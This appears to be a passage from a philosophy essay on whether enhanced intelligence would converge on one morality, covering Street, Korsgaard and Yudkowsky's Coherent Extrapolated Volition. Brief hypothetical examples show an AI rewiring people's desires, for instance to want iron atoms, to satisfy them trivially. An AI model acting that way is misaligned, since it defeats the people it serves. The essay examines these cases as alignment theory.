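Many clever people reject the axioms, which is awkward if the axioms are self-evident. Parfit took this worry seriously. He answered with the hopeful prediction that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, understood and thought hard about the arguments, and had nothing distorting their judgement.

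An uplift is about as close as we could come to testing this. Martin and Ines would know the facts and understand the arguments, but it would be hard to tell whether anything was distorting their judgement. If Ines knew everything relevant, reasoned superbly and still thought that the strong may use the weak, Parfit could say that something must be distorting her view. But unless he could identify the distortion without relying on her disagreement, no result could count against him.

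Parfit also thought that moral philosophers already agreed more than they realised. He compared Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists to people climbing the same mountain from different sides, and argued that the best versions of their theories coincide. But the consequentialism in his combined theory is about which rules would make things go best if everyone followed them. A review of *The Point of View of the Universe*, the 2014 book in which de Lazari-Radek and Singer expanded their defence of Sidgwick, notes that this leaves out the theory they favour, act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own results. So even philosophers who are optimistic about moral truth disagree about which moral theory is correct.

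### Is ethics like mathematics?

Nicholas Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, compares practical reasoning to mathematics. Knowledge of English has an upper limit, because nobody could know more of it than English speakers collectively know. Mathematics has no such limit, and Agar thinks practical reasoning has none either, since it depends on abilities such as logic, abstraction and memory, which can always improve. He therefore thinks we should treat sincere, cognitively superior beings as authorities on morality, as weaker students of mathematics defer to stronger ones. It still seems absurd to him that 0.99 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do.

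Agar starts from a ranking in which rocks have no moral status, sheep have some, and persons have more. Because minds could improve so far beyond ours, he thinks enhanced beings would probably recognise a fourth status above that of persons. We can't describe the abilities that would qualify someone for it, because we lack them. Beings with this status might be entitled to experiment on us as we experiment on monkeys, so Agar thinks it would be wrong to create them. If a posthuman Martin announced that he now mattered more than the rest of us, he would be making a moral claim that his starting values didn't contain.

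Agar's confidence in expert moral reasoning is extreme even for a moral realist. He relies on the philosopher Michael Smith, who holds that true moral claims are those people would accept if they were ideally rational and informed. But Smith's evidence for moral progress is only that people have gradually come to agree about slavery, democracy and the rights of women and workers. Someone can accept this evidence and still doubt that cleverer minds will settle every moral question in the way that mathematicians might one day settle every question about prime numbers.

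We can also check the claim that 0.99 recurring equals 1. If x is 0.99 recurring, then 10x is 9.99 recurring, and subtracting x leaves 9x = 9, so x is 1. Agar has no such proof for his fourth status. He argues by induction from three cases, using a ranking that persons drew up with themselves at the top. A posthuman who extended the ranking would have the same motive for getting it wrong.

A more basic problem is that proofs depend on axioms. Singer tells how Thomas Hobbes opened Euclid's *Elements* at the 47th theorem, swore it was impossible, and followed the proof back step by step until he was convinced. That theorem is Pythagoras's, and its proof depends on Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. In the nineteenth century mathematicians developed consistent geometries without this assumption, and in these the theorem is false. A mind far cleverer than Hobbes would find no mistake in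 either kind of geometry. In the same way, Martin and Ines might both reason perfectly and still reach different conclusions because they began with different moral axioms. The comparison with mathematics helps realists only if a smarter mind would also get better at seeing which moral axioms are true.

Sekatskaya (2026) uses the same comparison more cautiously in *Against Coercion*, a paper on whether AI systems could come to share human values. She thinks that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI systems would agree about them. She is not certain because nobody knows which moral claims are true or exactly how anyone would discover them.

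### Pearce and the bull's pain

Perhaps a mind could do without moral axioms if it could perceive enough. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, David Pearce begins with mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people may feel a stab of pain when they see someone else get hurt. He imagines a posthuman with a far stronger form of the condition, who understands other people's feelings and points of view better than they do themselves.

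People who doubt that intelligence brings benevolence often mention sociopaths with high IQs, who know that their victims suffer and don't care. Pearce replies that these sociopaths know somebody is in pain but can't adequately represent what the pain is like. He thinks that ordinary people share this defect to a lesser degree. Each of us experiences the world as if it centred on us, because this helped our ancestors to reproduce. A mind that could occupy every point of view would see its own self-interest as an error of perspective, like thinking that distant trees are smaller than near ones.

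If Pearce is right, selfishness is a kind of factual ignorance, and enough knowledge would cure it. We can test this by imagining that Ines has complete knowledge of what a bull feels when the sword goes in. If she feels the pain as her own, she has an excellent reason to make it stop, but she could do that by leaving the arena or switching off her new sense. If she knows exactly what the pain is like without being in pain herself, she could use this knowledge to hurt the bull more, as a skilled torturer might.

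Pearce could say that in neither case has Ines fully taken in the bull's point of view, from which the pain is awful and has to stop. This argument has some merit. When people have toothache, their reason to get rid of it seems to come from how it feels, not from whose tooth it is. The bull's pain also feels terrible. If Ines thinks there is a reason to stop her own pain but none to stop the bull's, she ought to explain why it matters whose pain it is.

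However, Ines can explain this by saying that every reason is a reason for somebody, and that the bull's pain gives the bull a reason to escape but doesn't give her a reason to help. This may be callous, but it doesn't require her to be wrong about bulls or to think she is the centre of the world. Singer withdrew his argument because being one among many doesn't imply mattering equally, and perfect access to other minds doesn't change that. Knowing what pain is like for another creature gives Ines a reason to relieve it only if pain is bad whoever feels it. That claim is about as plausible as moral claims get, and vivid knowledge of pain makes it hard to ignore, but it is still a moral premise, and she would have to see that it was true.

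Pearce also builds some morality into his definition of intelligence. His criteria for a "full-spectrum" superintelligence include the ability to tell what is important from what is trivial, and he admits what matters is hugely contentious. He suggests such a mind might rebuild us as blissful angels, and he doubts it would want human beings to stay as they are. Someone who thought people have a right to refuse this change could know exactly how everyone felt before and after it and still object.

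### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The realist's argument so far requires a mind that can see that certain basic moral claims are true. Sharon Street's Darwinian dilemma threatens this step, because evolution has influenced our sense of which moral claims are basic. Most people think they should look after their children, return favours and punish cheats, and creatures inclined to do these things left more descendants. Street asks realists how this influence relates to the moral truth.

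Moral realists might say that evolution's influence on our values is unrelated to moral truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course, since we might arrive, but only by remarkable luck.

Realists might say instead that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. This is a scientific hypothesis, and another hypothesis explains our moral feelings better. Parents who felt that they ought to feed their children had more children who survived, and this would have happened whether or not the feeling was correct. Adding moral truth to this account explains nothing further.

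Under different conditions, we would presumably have formed different moral convictions. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which shares its title with de Lazari-Radek and Singer's article, Crisp (2025) recalls Darwin's suggestion that if we had resembled bees, we would think a mother ought to kill her fertile daughters. The alien may well find this belief reasonable, since members of its species begin life by eating their siblings.

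Even a much more intelligent mind might fail to notice and correct such mistakes. Street argues that we can only assess our moral beliefs in the light of other moral beliefs, and evolution has influenced those too. If bathroom scales read three kilos too high, give or take a little random error, someone who weighs himself a thousand times and takes the average will remove the random error, but the result will still be three kilos too high. Similarly, if the uplift only makes Martin's values more consistent, it will remove the errors that conflict with his other beliefs and keep the ones that all his beliefs share. The posthuman Martin might be much more confident than the bus driver was without being any closer to the truth.

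Street concludes that realism is false, not that nothing matters. She thinks that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things. On this view, Martin's scales can't be wrong in this way, because there is no independent weight for them to measure.

### Did reason outgrow its origin?

De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that our general ability to reason can reach truths that never helped anyone survive, such as those of calculus. If Sidgwick's axiom about everyone's good is a necessary truth, rational beings could come to see it in a similar way, and not by chance. They also think the axiom is unlikely to be a product of natural selection, because creatures who cared as much about strangers as about their own offspring would have had fewer descendants. Sidgwick himself thought that Darwin's bees raised doubts about common-sense rules but not about a principle as abstract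 as his.

Singer finds some support for this in experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene. Most people say they would pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wouldn't push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Greene scanned people's brains as they considered such cases and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the violence was close and personal. Singer thinks this is because our ancestors could kill each other by pushing but not by pulling a switch, so only the thought of pushing triggers an evolved emotional reaction. He thinks a rational being would discount that reaction and save the five. He accepts that critics have questioned Greene's results, and that brain scans can't by themselves prove any moral view right or wrong.

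If this is correct, a smarter mind can find out where its feelings came from and check them against what it sees by reason alone. But the parallel with counting is imperfect. Baboons that miscount the hunters get shot, so evolution favored accurate counting long before anyone extended it to calculus. Nothing comparable happened to ancestors who were wrong about the moral importance of strangers. We therefore have less reason to trust our sense of what is self-evident in ethics than in arithmetic. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that our ancestors used reasoning for many purposes, and that ethics is just another use for it. That may be true, but only if reasoning alone can discover morality, which Street denies.

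Even if reason gives us an independent way to weigh moral claims, it isn't clear that it favours their axiom. They hoped to break Sidgwick's tie between egoism and impartiality by explaining egoism away as a product of evolution. Crisp objects that evolution would have favoured people who were partial to themselves and their families, not pure egoists who would abandon their children whenever it suited them. Pure egoism is therefore about as surprising a product of natural selection as pure impartiality. Some concern for oneself is useful, but that doesn't discredit it, just as the usefulness of arithmetic is no reason to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12.

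Kahane (2014) presents a more damaging dilemma. If an evolutionary explanation discredits partiality, it should also discredit the conviction that suffering is bad, since evolution obviously explains why animals mind being hurt. Utilitarians need that conviction, and so does Pearce. But if they can defend it despite its evolutionary origin, their evolutionary argument against partiality fails. A utilitarian might answer that anyone in pain knows directly that it is bad, however that knowledge evolved. This is a good answer about one's own pain, but it doesn't help Ines with the bull.

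### Third-factor explanations

Other realists reply that the match is no coincidence, because what evolution favoured really is valuable. David Enoch, the critic of idealising subjectivism, assumes that survival is usually good. Evolution gave us beliefs that favour whatever helps us to survive, so these beliefs will often be true. Survival is a third factor that connects the beliefs to the truth, though the truth neither caused the beliefs nor depends on them. Other philosophers make a similar argument about pleasure and pain.

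This explains how a realist's beliefs could match the moral facts without a miracle, but it starts from the belief that survival is good, which is the kind of moral belief Street wants the realist to justify. The alien could likewise say that large territories are good and that evolution gave its species beliefs that favour acquiring them, so those beliefs are often true. Martin's explanation and the alien's are equally neat, and where their values conflict, at least one of them is mistaken.

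Realists can fairly reply that nobody can defend a basic source of knowledge without relying on it. We can't show that our eyes are reliable without using them, for example. But we can at least check what we see against touch and against instruments that work on quite different principles. Third-factor explanations provide no such check. They may entitle realists to keep their moral beliefs, but they give no reason to expect that a more intelligent mind would correct those beliefs or that the alien would come to share them. The appeal to general reasoning is shakier but would achieve more, because if it succeeds, Martin, Ines and the alien could all discover the same thing.

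### When good reasoners disagree

Crisp's view of egoism has changed since 2012, and his reasons suggest how an uplift might change Ines's mind. He imagines visiting two planets. On one, rational beings give up something of value for no reason. On the other, they happily sacrifice their own good for others and attach no importance to who benefits. He finds the wasteful beings less rational than the selfless ones, which suggests to him that value is a more secure basis for judgement than identity.

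Crisp also thinks egoism depends on the idea of a self that lasts through time, which may not survive scrutiny. Parfit wrote that when he stopped believing in such a self as a separate fact, his life no longer felt like a glass tunnel, and the difference between himself and other people seemed smaller. A posthuman Ines might discover that there are only moments of experience and nobody who has them. This discovery would be about metaphysics, not morality, and it would leave her with less to be selfish about. But Crisp concedes that she might remain an egoist. An egoist who thinks a person is only a series of connected experiences can still try to make her own series go as well as possible.

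Crisp no longer thinks anyone should be confident about these matters. Equally able and well-informed philosophers disagree with him, and he sees no good reason to think himself better placed than they are, so he recommends suspending judgement. He thinks the main moral theories look as far from agreement as they did a century ago. It is doubtful that moral philosophers lack only the intelligence an uplift would provide, because they often can't agree whether an argument works even when they all understand it. An optimist can reply that the problems are simply too hard for human brains, and that mathematicians have also needed centuries to solve some problems. But once somebody finds a proof, other mathematicians can usually agree that it works.

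A more intelligent mind might even find ethics harder. Corabi (2017), in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, argues that moral reasoning might lead a superintelligent AI to adopt several conflicting goals, and that there is a realistic possibility that it would then be unable to act at all, though he doesn't claim to have reached a firm conclusion. Sidgwick's dualism shows how something similar could happen to an uplifted person. If Ines came to see with perfect clarity both that she should aim at her own good and that she should aim at everyone's, she would understand more about morality than before, but she still wouldn't know whether to spend her savings on a villa or on a sanctuary for retired bulls.

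## Is morality already present in a person who could become smarter?

Perhaps Martin and Ines don't need to discover any moral axioms, because they already have everything they need. According to the already-present claim, given the non-moral facts, an agent's existing values or rational capacities determine the morality that the agent would reach through an uplift. The uplift would then reveal the agent's morality without adding to it.

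Moral realists can agree that Ines needs some rational capacities before her uplift to find moral truths after it. But they don't think her capacities determine what those truths are, any more than good eyesight determines the height of a mountain. The already-present claim implies that the truths themselves would be different if Ines had different values, or if acting for reasons were a different sort of activity.

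The claim comes in two forms. In the Kantian form, the ability to act for reasons determines what is moral. Every rational agent has that ability, so Martin, Ines and the alien all have the same morality in them, however different their feelings. In the other form, each agent's own values determine what is moral, so there may be as many moralities as there are sets of values. The summary *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"* explains why the choice between these forms also matters for machines. A machine that began as a copy of a human brain would start with something like human values, which is reassuring if Hume was right that values are independent of intelligence. If Kant was right, people would have less control over a superintelligent machine's values, but a more rational machine would have better values.

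### Korsgaard's argument from agency

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, gives the best-known recent argument for the Kantian form. In outline, it goes like this:

1. People can step back from their desires. Martin wants a second pint at lunch, but he can ask whether wanting it is a good enough reason to drink it.
2. To answer, he needs more than the desire. He relies on what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, which is a description under which he values himself and finds his life worth living. As a bus driver, he has a reason to stay sober.
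3. He could stop caring about being a bus driver, or a father, or a Liverpool supporter. But he needs some practical identity, because without one he would have no reasons and couldn't act at all.
4. He needs one because he is a reflective being, and this is what Korsgaard means by his humanity. His humanity is therefore the source of all his reasons, and if he takes any of them seriously he must value it.
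5. Reasons aren't private. If Martin's humanity gives him reasons, it also gives reasons to other people, and their humanity gives reasons to him.
6. He must therefore value the humanity of everyone.

In a passage that Philosophy News reproduces, Korsgaard concludes that human beings are valuable and that "Enlightenment morality is true."

If the argument works, Ines has been contradicting herself for years by believing that the strong may use weaker people. She acts for reasons whenever she books a seat at a bullfight, so she must value her own humanity and therefore everyone else's. An uplift would only have to make her think this through. Kant's principle doesn't obviously protect the bull, because it protects humanity, which he identified with our rational nature. But Korsgaard argues in *Fellow Creatures* that Kantians also have duties to animals, because people who treat their own pain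 as a reason are valuing something they share with other animals.

In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard admits that readers have doubted several points in the argument. Step 4 is an obvious one to question. A king can be the source of every knighthood in his kingdom without being a knight, so the source of all value may not have to be valuable itself. Korsgaard can reply that a person who thought his own judgement worthless would have no grounds for pursuing what it recommends, just as it would be odd to follow a restaurant guide whose author you thought had no taste. That is a fair reply, but it shows only that Martin must trust his judgement to some extent, which is much less than treating it as an end in itself.

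The argument depends even more on step 5. Korsgaard supports it with Wittgenstein's argument that a language can't be private. If words can only have meanings that other people could grasp, then perhaps reasons must be shareable too. She gives the example of a man tormenting a stranger, who asks him, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" In her view, the man can't hear the question as mere noise, so he has to acknowledge a reason to stop.

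But people can share a reason by merely understanding it or by also making it their own. A chess player must understand why her opponent wants to take her queen in order to play properly, but she still has no reason to help. Ines could likewise understand anybody's reasons without adopting them. Wittgenstein's argument, if sound, shows that reasons must be intelligible to others, but Korsgaard needs them to have a claim on others. Without that step, her argument shows only that Ines must value herself in order to act, which Ines already does.

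### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

The other form of the claim looks for morality in what a person already cares about. It developed partly from Roderick Firth's 1952 theory, which wasn't about anyone's own values. Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experiences, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise normal.

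The last condition is a problem because a normal member of the alien's species might dispassionately approve of young aliens eating their siblings. Several later philosophers replaced the observer with an adviser, an improved version of the person who wants to know what to do.

Peter Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If Lonnie knew all the relevant facts, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, and Railton takes this to show what is good for Lonnie. Railton asks what the improved Lonnie would want the ordinary Lonnie to do, which can differ from what the improved Lonnie would do himself. Michael Smith illustrates the difference with a squash player who has just lost badly and is furious. A perfectly rational version of him would walk over and shake his opponent's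 hand. But if the actual player walked over, he would hit his opponent with the racket, so a sensible adviser would tell him to leave the court.

These philosophers disagree about how much morality the adviser would find. Railton uses the adviser to explain what is good for one person. For moral rightness, he asks what would be best if everyone's interests counted equally, and he accepts that somebody could know the answer and not care. Ines's improved self might therefore advise her to keep going to bullfights, even if bullfighting were wrong.

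Smith thinks that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances, and that if they wouldn't, there would be no moral reasons at all. This makes his view very close to the Kantian one. David Lewis, more cautiously, held that something is valuable if we would want to want it after imagining it as fully as possible, where "we" are people whose dispositions resemble the speaker's. On Lewis's view, whether Ines is one of Martin's "we" depends on her psychology.

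An uplift would turn the imaginary adviser into a real one. Posthuman Martin could advise the bus driver on what to have for dinner, if he still cared about him. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommend theories of this kind as a promising basis for a machine's values. They first argue that every explicit moral theory has consequences most people would hate if an all-powerful genie enforced it to the letter.

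### Yudkowsky's fixed question

A machine that tried to satisfy people's actual desires would be no safer. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that it might rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a similar example in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008). A programmer tells an AI to do what he wants, and the AI makes him want iron atoms because they are easy to supply in large quantities.

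Yudkowsky thinks the example shows that people don't regard a future as good simply because its inhabitants want whatever it contains. They ask whether anybody got hurt, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and many other things. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he argues that the word "right" is a name for this enormous question. People embody the question without being able to write it down, much as they can recognise a grammatical sentence without being able to state the rules of grammar.

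The question is fixed in the sense that if someone slipped Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill people, killing people still wouldn't be right. He might kill them, but something other than morality would then be controlling what he did. By contrast, a moral argument can change his values without taking him away from morality, because the question specifies the arguments that would sway him, which can even include arguments that would change what he counts as an argument. Martin's opinion of pork can therefore change completely while his question stays the same.

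Yudkowsky thinks the word "should" refers to the things a moral question is about, such as people's safety and happiness, and not to the speaker's own future choices. This view is easy to confuse with an ideal adviser theory. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested, as a summary, that "I should do this" means "I would try to do this if I were fully informed", but Yudkowsky rejected it.

Ord then tested the view with a hypothetical woman, Mary, who cares only about her own pleasure. Certain arguments would lead her to care equally about everyone's, and after that no further argument would change her mind. Ord asked whether Mary's question about what she should do concerns her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky replied that it includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to those arguments, and that the ordinary use of "should" takes the responsiveness into account. Mary should therefore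 probably maximise everyone's pleasure, even though she has never considered anyone else's.

That reply brings Yudkowsky quite close to the summary he rejected. The main remaining difference is how he treats the pill. He judges the person who swallows it by the question that person embodied beforehand. An adviser theorist could do the same by specifying that the adviser must develop from a person's actual present values. Lewis considered this kind of move and thought it made the underlying worry harder to express but did not remove it. The worry is that if our psychology had been different, we would have used "right" for something else and been just as sure of ourselves.

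Ord and other readers thought this made Yudkowsky's position a kind of relativism. He has told people not to expect an argument that would persuade every possible mind, and he thinks no moral argument would move an AI that wanted only paperclips. However, he expects a great deal of moral overlap between humans, because they share most of their psychology. According to LessWrong, the online forum that hosts these essays, Yudkowsky worried that the series had failed to convey its central point.

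### The calculator and the sum

Yudkowsky uses two calculators to explain what he means by a fixed question. When somebody presses 2, + and 3, the first is meant to calculate 2 + 3, and the second is meant to calculate what it will itself display. The first could display 6 by mistake, but anything the second displays will be correct. People would be like the second calculator if wanting something made it right, but Yudkowsky thinks they are like the first.

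Suppose somebody types 7,391 × 8,462 into the first calculator. The question already has only one answer, 62,542,642, even though that number isn't stored anywhere in the machine until the chip computes it. A faster chip would find the same answer sooner. If Martin is like this, the answer about pork was settled while he was still eating it. That would explain how a person's own morality could surprise him, and how he could be wrong about it for 45 years.

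The comparison fails if the order of the arguments matters. We can multiply numbers in any order and get the same product, but Yudkowsky admits that hearing the same arguments in different orders might lead a person to settle on different values. For example, someone's concern for animals might start at 10, with one argument adding 5 to it and another doubling it. She ends up at 30 if she hears them in that order and at 25 if she hears them in reverse. Her starting values and the arguments don't determine an answer until somebody chooses an order, and Yudkowsky accepts that this choice is itself open to moral challenge.

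It is also much easier to tell when a calculator is faulty. If it displays 6 for 2 + 3, we conclude it is broken, because we know its makers wanted it to add. Someone who didn't know this might think it was working perfectly and was meant to add two numbers and then add 1. Martin has no maker whose intentions could settle what his question is. When he feels nothing for pigs, he may be getting the answer wrong, or his question may not cover pigs.

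Yudkowsky's solution is to examine each part of our morality using all the rest. He recommends this even for feelings that seem like moral intuitions, such as disgust at interracial marriage, which we can weigh against the argument that such a marriage harms nobody. This works well when a single feeling conflicts with nearly everything else a person believes. But when a person's values are more evenly divided, there may be no fact about which ones are mistaken.

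### What humanity would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had already tried to extend this kind of thinking to all of humanity. It proposed that the first superintelligent AI work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together. In its simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B.

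In a harder case, Fred wants to murder Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. But he does hate Steve, and all his stated reasons for the murder are rationalisations. If he had less hatred, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that, on reflection, Fred would not want the murder. The extrapolation follows Fred's wish to be a better person, which he already has.

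Yudkowsky rates extrapolations in three ways. **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is. **Muddle** is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the point about the diamond at once, but he might need years of education to accept others, and some might never make sense to him.

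People's extrapolated wishes may still conflict. The AI is meant to act only where they agree, and otherwise to leave people's options open. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of people could block a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should shut down safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky says in the same document that these rules about agreement may not belong in the AI's initial design.

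In the worst case, people agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20 per cent of people care about being nice once the AI has extrapolated their wishes. The rest might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them. He calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to design the AI to rule it out, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone else. At most, he allows a "Last Judge", who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off. Others object to giving one generation so much influence, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that the proposal merely hands the future to that generation's arbitrary preferences.

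Yudkowsky also writes that he would refuse to help people get some things even if they coherently wanted them, and that the AI's conclusions would have no moral authority. This suggests that we should treat the proposal as a fair way to decide under uncertainty rather than a definition of what is right. If the nice minority lost the vote, its members could still say that torture was wrong, and Yudkowsky would presumably agree.

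The proposal doesn't assume that morality depends on our values. If some chain of moral reasoning exists that any open-minded human would have to accept, the AI should find it and act on it. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen, but a moral realist who does could support the same plan.

### A better-informed villain

In criticising Korsgaard, Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula whose ultimate aim is to make other people suffer, an example Sharon Street later took up. This Caligula makes no factual mistakes and has no second thoughts. If his values already contain the morality he would reach through an uplift, that morality is a torturer's, and the uplift will only make him better at torture.

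A Kantian will say that Caligula contradicts himself, because he acts for reasons and must therefore value the humanity of his victims. This argument depends on the doubtful step about private reasons. Caligula illustrates the doubt, because he needs to know exactly why his victims want to escape, and he still stops them from escaping. Smith could say that if Caligula wouldn't come to share our desires even when fully rational, then nobody has any moral reasons. One imaginary case seems too little reason to accept that conclusion.

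Street thinks that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things, and she accepts that Caligula would therefore have good reason to torture people. To make this easier to believe, she points out how strange he would have to be. Real cruel people also want friends, get bored and feel hurt when others despise them, so they usually have some reason of their own to change. A creature with none of these feelings would be more like the alien than like a cruel human, so it is less surprising that our arguments wouldn't move it.

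Coherence does at least rule out some strange sets of preferences. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would schedule an agonising operation for a Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on the Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to Street, considers a version in which his preferences change at midnight, so that he spends each Tuesday regretting the arrangement. As Street pointed out, the man's earlier and later selves are then in conflict. An uplift might well cure him, since he would have a reason of his own to resolve that conflict. Caligula has no such conflict, because he always enjoys torture.

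Yudkowsky deals with villains differently. He imagines three people who find a pie, one of whom is a psychopath who insists on having all of it. Yudkowsky holds that fairness still means a third each, because the word "fair" doesn't refer to what everybody present accepts. The psychopath is asking a different question, about how to get the pie, rather than giving a wrong answer to the question about fairness. This explains why we needn't withdraw our judgement when he disagrees, but he can use the same explanation against us. If he has a word for his own question, he can use it to criticise us with equal confidence.

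It also concedes that morality isn't already present in the psychopath. Yudkowsky suggests that we might persuade him to take a pill that would make him more like other people by arguing that it would make him happier. If he took it and then shared the pie, his concern for fairness would have come from the pill. The version of the claim based on an agent's own values therefore can't be true of every possible agent, though it may still be true of Martin and most other people. How many people are exceptions depends partly on what real psychopaths are like, which is a question for psychologists.

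### Statues in the marble

If Martin's morality is already present in him only because something could turn him into a person who held it, then so is every other morality. In the same way, every block of marble of the right size contains both Michelangelo's *David* and a life-sized Donald Duck, because a sculptor could carve either one. The murder pill could turn Martin into a murderer, so a murderer's morality would already be present in him too, and the claim that his morality is already present would be trivially true.

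To avoid this, defenders of the claim have to say which changes count. Yudkowsky counts learning a new fact but not receiving a drug. He also recognises that phrases like "all the relevant arguments" rely on an unstated distinction between changes we approve of and changes we don't. He thinks this is unavoidable, because Martin has only his own values to judge what counts as a good argument.

But if Martin's present values do the screening, they might screen out too much. One reader of *Morality as Fixed Computation* said he wouldn't take murder-lovers' moral arguments seriously. Another asked him whether someone born in 1800 would have been entitled to dismiss the arguments against slavery in the same way. A slave owner whose values kept him from listening to abolitionists could never learn from them.

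Looser screening could allow a series of changes whose result the original person would reject. Ord described someone whose present values approve of a second set of values, which in turn approve of a third set that the present values would reject. He asked whether two good changes had made a bad one. Yudkowsky answered that this is what progress looks like, and that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilisation. He may be right about the Greeks. But if each step only has to satisfy the person who has taken the previous one, a long enough series of steps might lead almost anywhere, and calling the destination "already present" would tell us very little about the original person.

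The claim is substantial only if it excludes some outcomes. Its defenders should state in advance which changes are permitted, as in any fair uplift, and what result would prove them wrong. For instance, someone might claim that Martin's values already exclude bullfighting, and allow him new facts, better memory and better reasoning but no editing of his desires. If posthuman Martin then chose to attend bullfights regularly, the claim would be false. Nobody can run this test yet, but it shows that the claim needn't be empty. Korsgaard's version is less likely to be empty because it predicts which principles every agent will reach, but the argument for those principles may fail.

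### Acorns and oaks

Even if an uplift would lead Martin to a single morality, he might not have it now. An acorn can grow into an oak, but as Judith Jarvis Thomson remarked in a paper on abortion, acorns aren't oak trees. Likewise, a person can have the capacity to become moral without already having morality.

Yudkowsky considers what would happen if an AI took a six-month-old baby's mind and extrapolated only what was in it. He fears that the baby would grow into a sort of super-infant and never become a recognisable human adult. The expectation that babies will grow up to be like the rest of us comes from their genes and parents, not their minds. A baby's future morality depends on a great deal that the baby doesn't yet contain.

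Defenders of the already-present claim can reply that there are different kinds of capacity. A sleeping Frenchwoman and an English baby are both able to speak French, in a sense, but the Frenchwoman only has to wake up, while the baby would need years to learn the language. Korsgaard can say that adults have the capacity to reflect on their reasons in the Frenchwoman's sense, since they use it every day. Martin's hatred of cruelty is also more like the Frenchwoman's capacity than the baby's. He already applies it to dogs, and he only needs some facts about pigs to apply it to them too.

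Mary is harder to classify because she would respond to arguments for caring about other people but has never cared about anyone except herself. We could reasonably say that a wider concern was latent in her if a short conversation, drawing on things she already believed, were enough to change her. If the change took a century of reading and a new circle of friends, it would be more accurate to say that she had acquired the concern. The two cases differ in degree, and Yudkowsky's notion of distance is a rough attempt to measure that difference.

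The reply works better for the content of morality than for moral understanding. Anyone who knows the rules of chess has, in a sense, all they need to solve any chess problem, since the rules and the position determine the solution. But a beginner still doesn't understand chess as well as a grandmaster. Similarly, before his uplift Martin lacked the abilities that Hills counts as understanding, at least about pigs, even if his values already determined what he ought to think about them. The claim that morality was already present in him could therefore be entirely true, and the uplift would still have given him new moral understanding.

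## Would different routes to greater intelligence lead to the same morality?

If Martin's morality was settled before his uplift, it shouldn't matter much how the uplift went. We can test this by imagining that he goes through it twice, with the same enhancements and the same arguments in a different order.

### Two Martins

Suppose that three things happen to Martin on his way to becoming posthuman:

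- He spends a day as a pig on its way to slaughter, and comes back convinced that killing a pig wrongs it, however pleasant its life has been.
- He meets an argument for distrusting vivid moral feelings. It starts from Street's Darwinian dilemma and concludes that he should discount any such feeling that he can't defend on other grounds.
- He meets the familiar argument that a short, pleasant life is better for a pig than none, so it is good to breed happy pigs for food.

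In the first uplift, Martin has his day as a pig first, and his new conviction becomes the moral belief he is surest of. When he hears an argument that he should discount it, he concludes that the argument must be flawed, as he would with a clever argument that he had no hands. He also rejects the argument for breeding pigs, and ends up wanting to close every pig farm in the country.

In the second uplift, he hears the argument for distrust when he has nothing to lose by accepting it, so he accepts it. His day as a pig horrifies him just as much, but he recognises the horror as the kind of feeling he has agreed to discount. He still thinks pigs shouldn't suffer, because he can defend that belief on other grounds. But he no longer trusts his feeling that killing them is wrong, and the third argument persuades him. This Martin wants millions more pigs, kept happily and killed painlessly, and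 thinks closing the farms would be a terrible waste of good lives.

An example with invented numbers shows that neither Martin has to be careless. Suppose his conviction about killing has a weight of 10, the argument for distrust 5 and the argument for breeding 4. Accepting the argument for distrust cuts the conviction's weight to a quarter. Whenever two of these conflict, Martin keeps the weightier one. The first Martin keeps his conviction because it outweighs each argument in turn, and it would outweigh both together. The second Martin has accepted the argument for distrust, so his conviction weighs only 2.5, less than either argument. Both Martins can reconsider everything at the end without changing their minds.

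Each can also explain where the other went wrong. The first thinks the second dulled his emotions before examining the question, while the second thinks the first was badly frightened before he had learned to correct for the effect of fear on his judgment.

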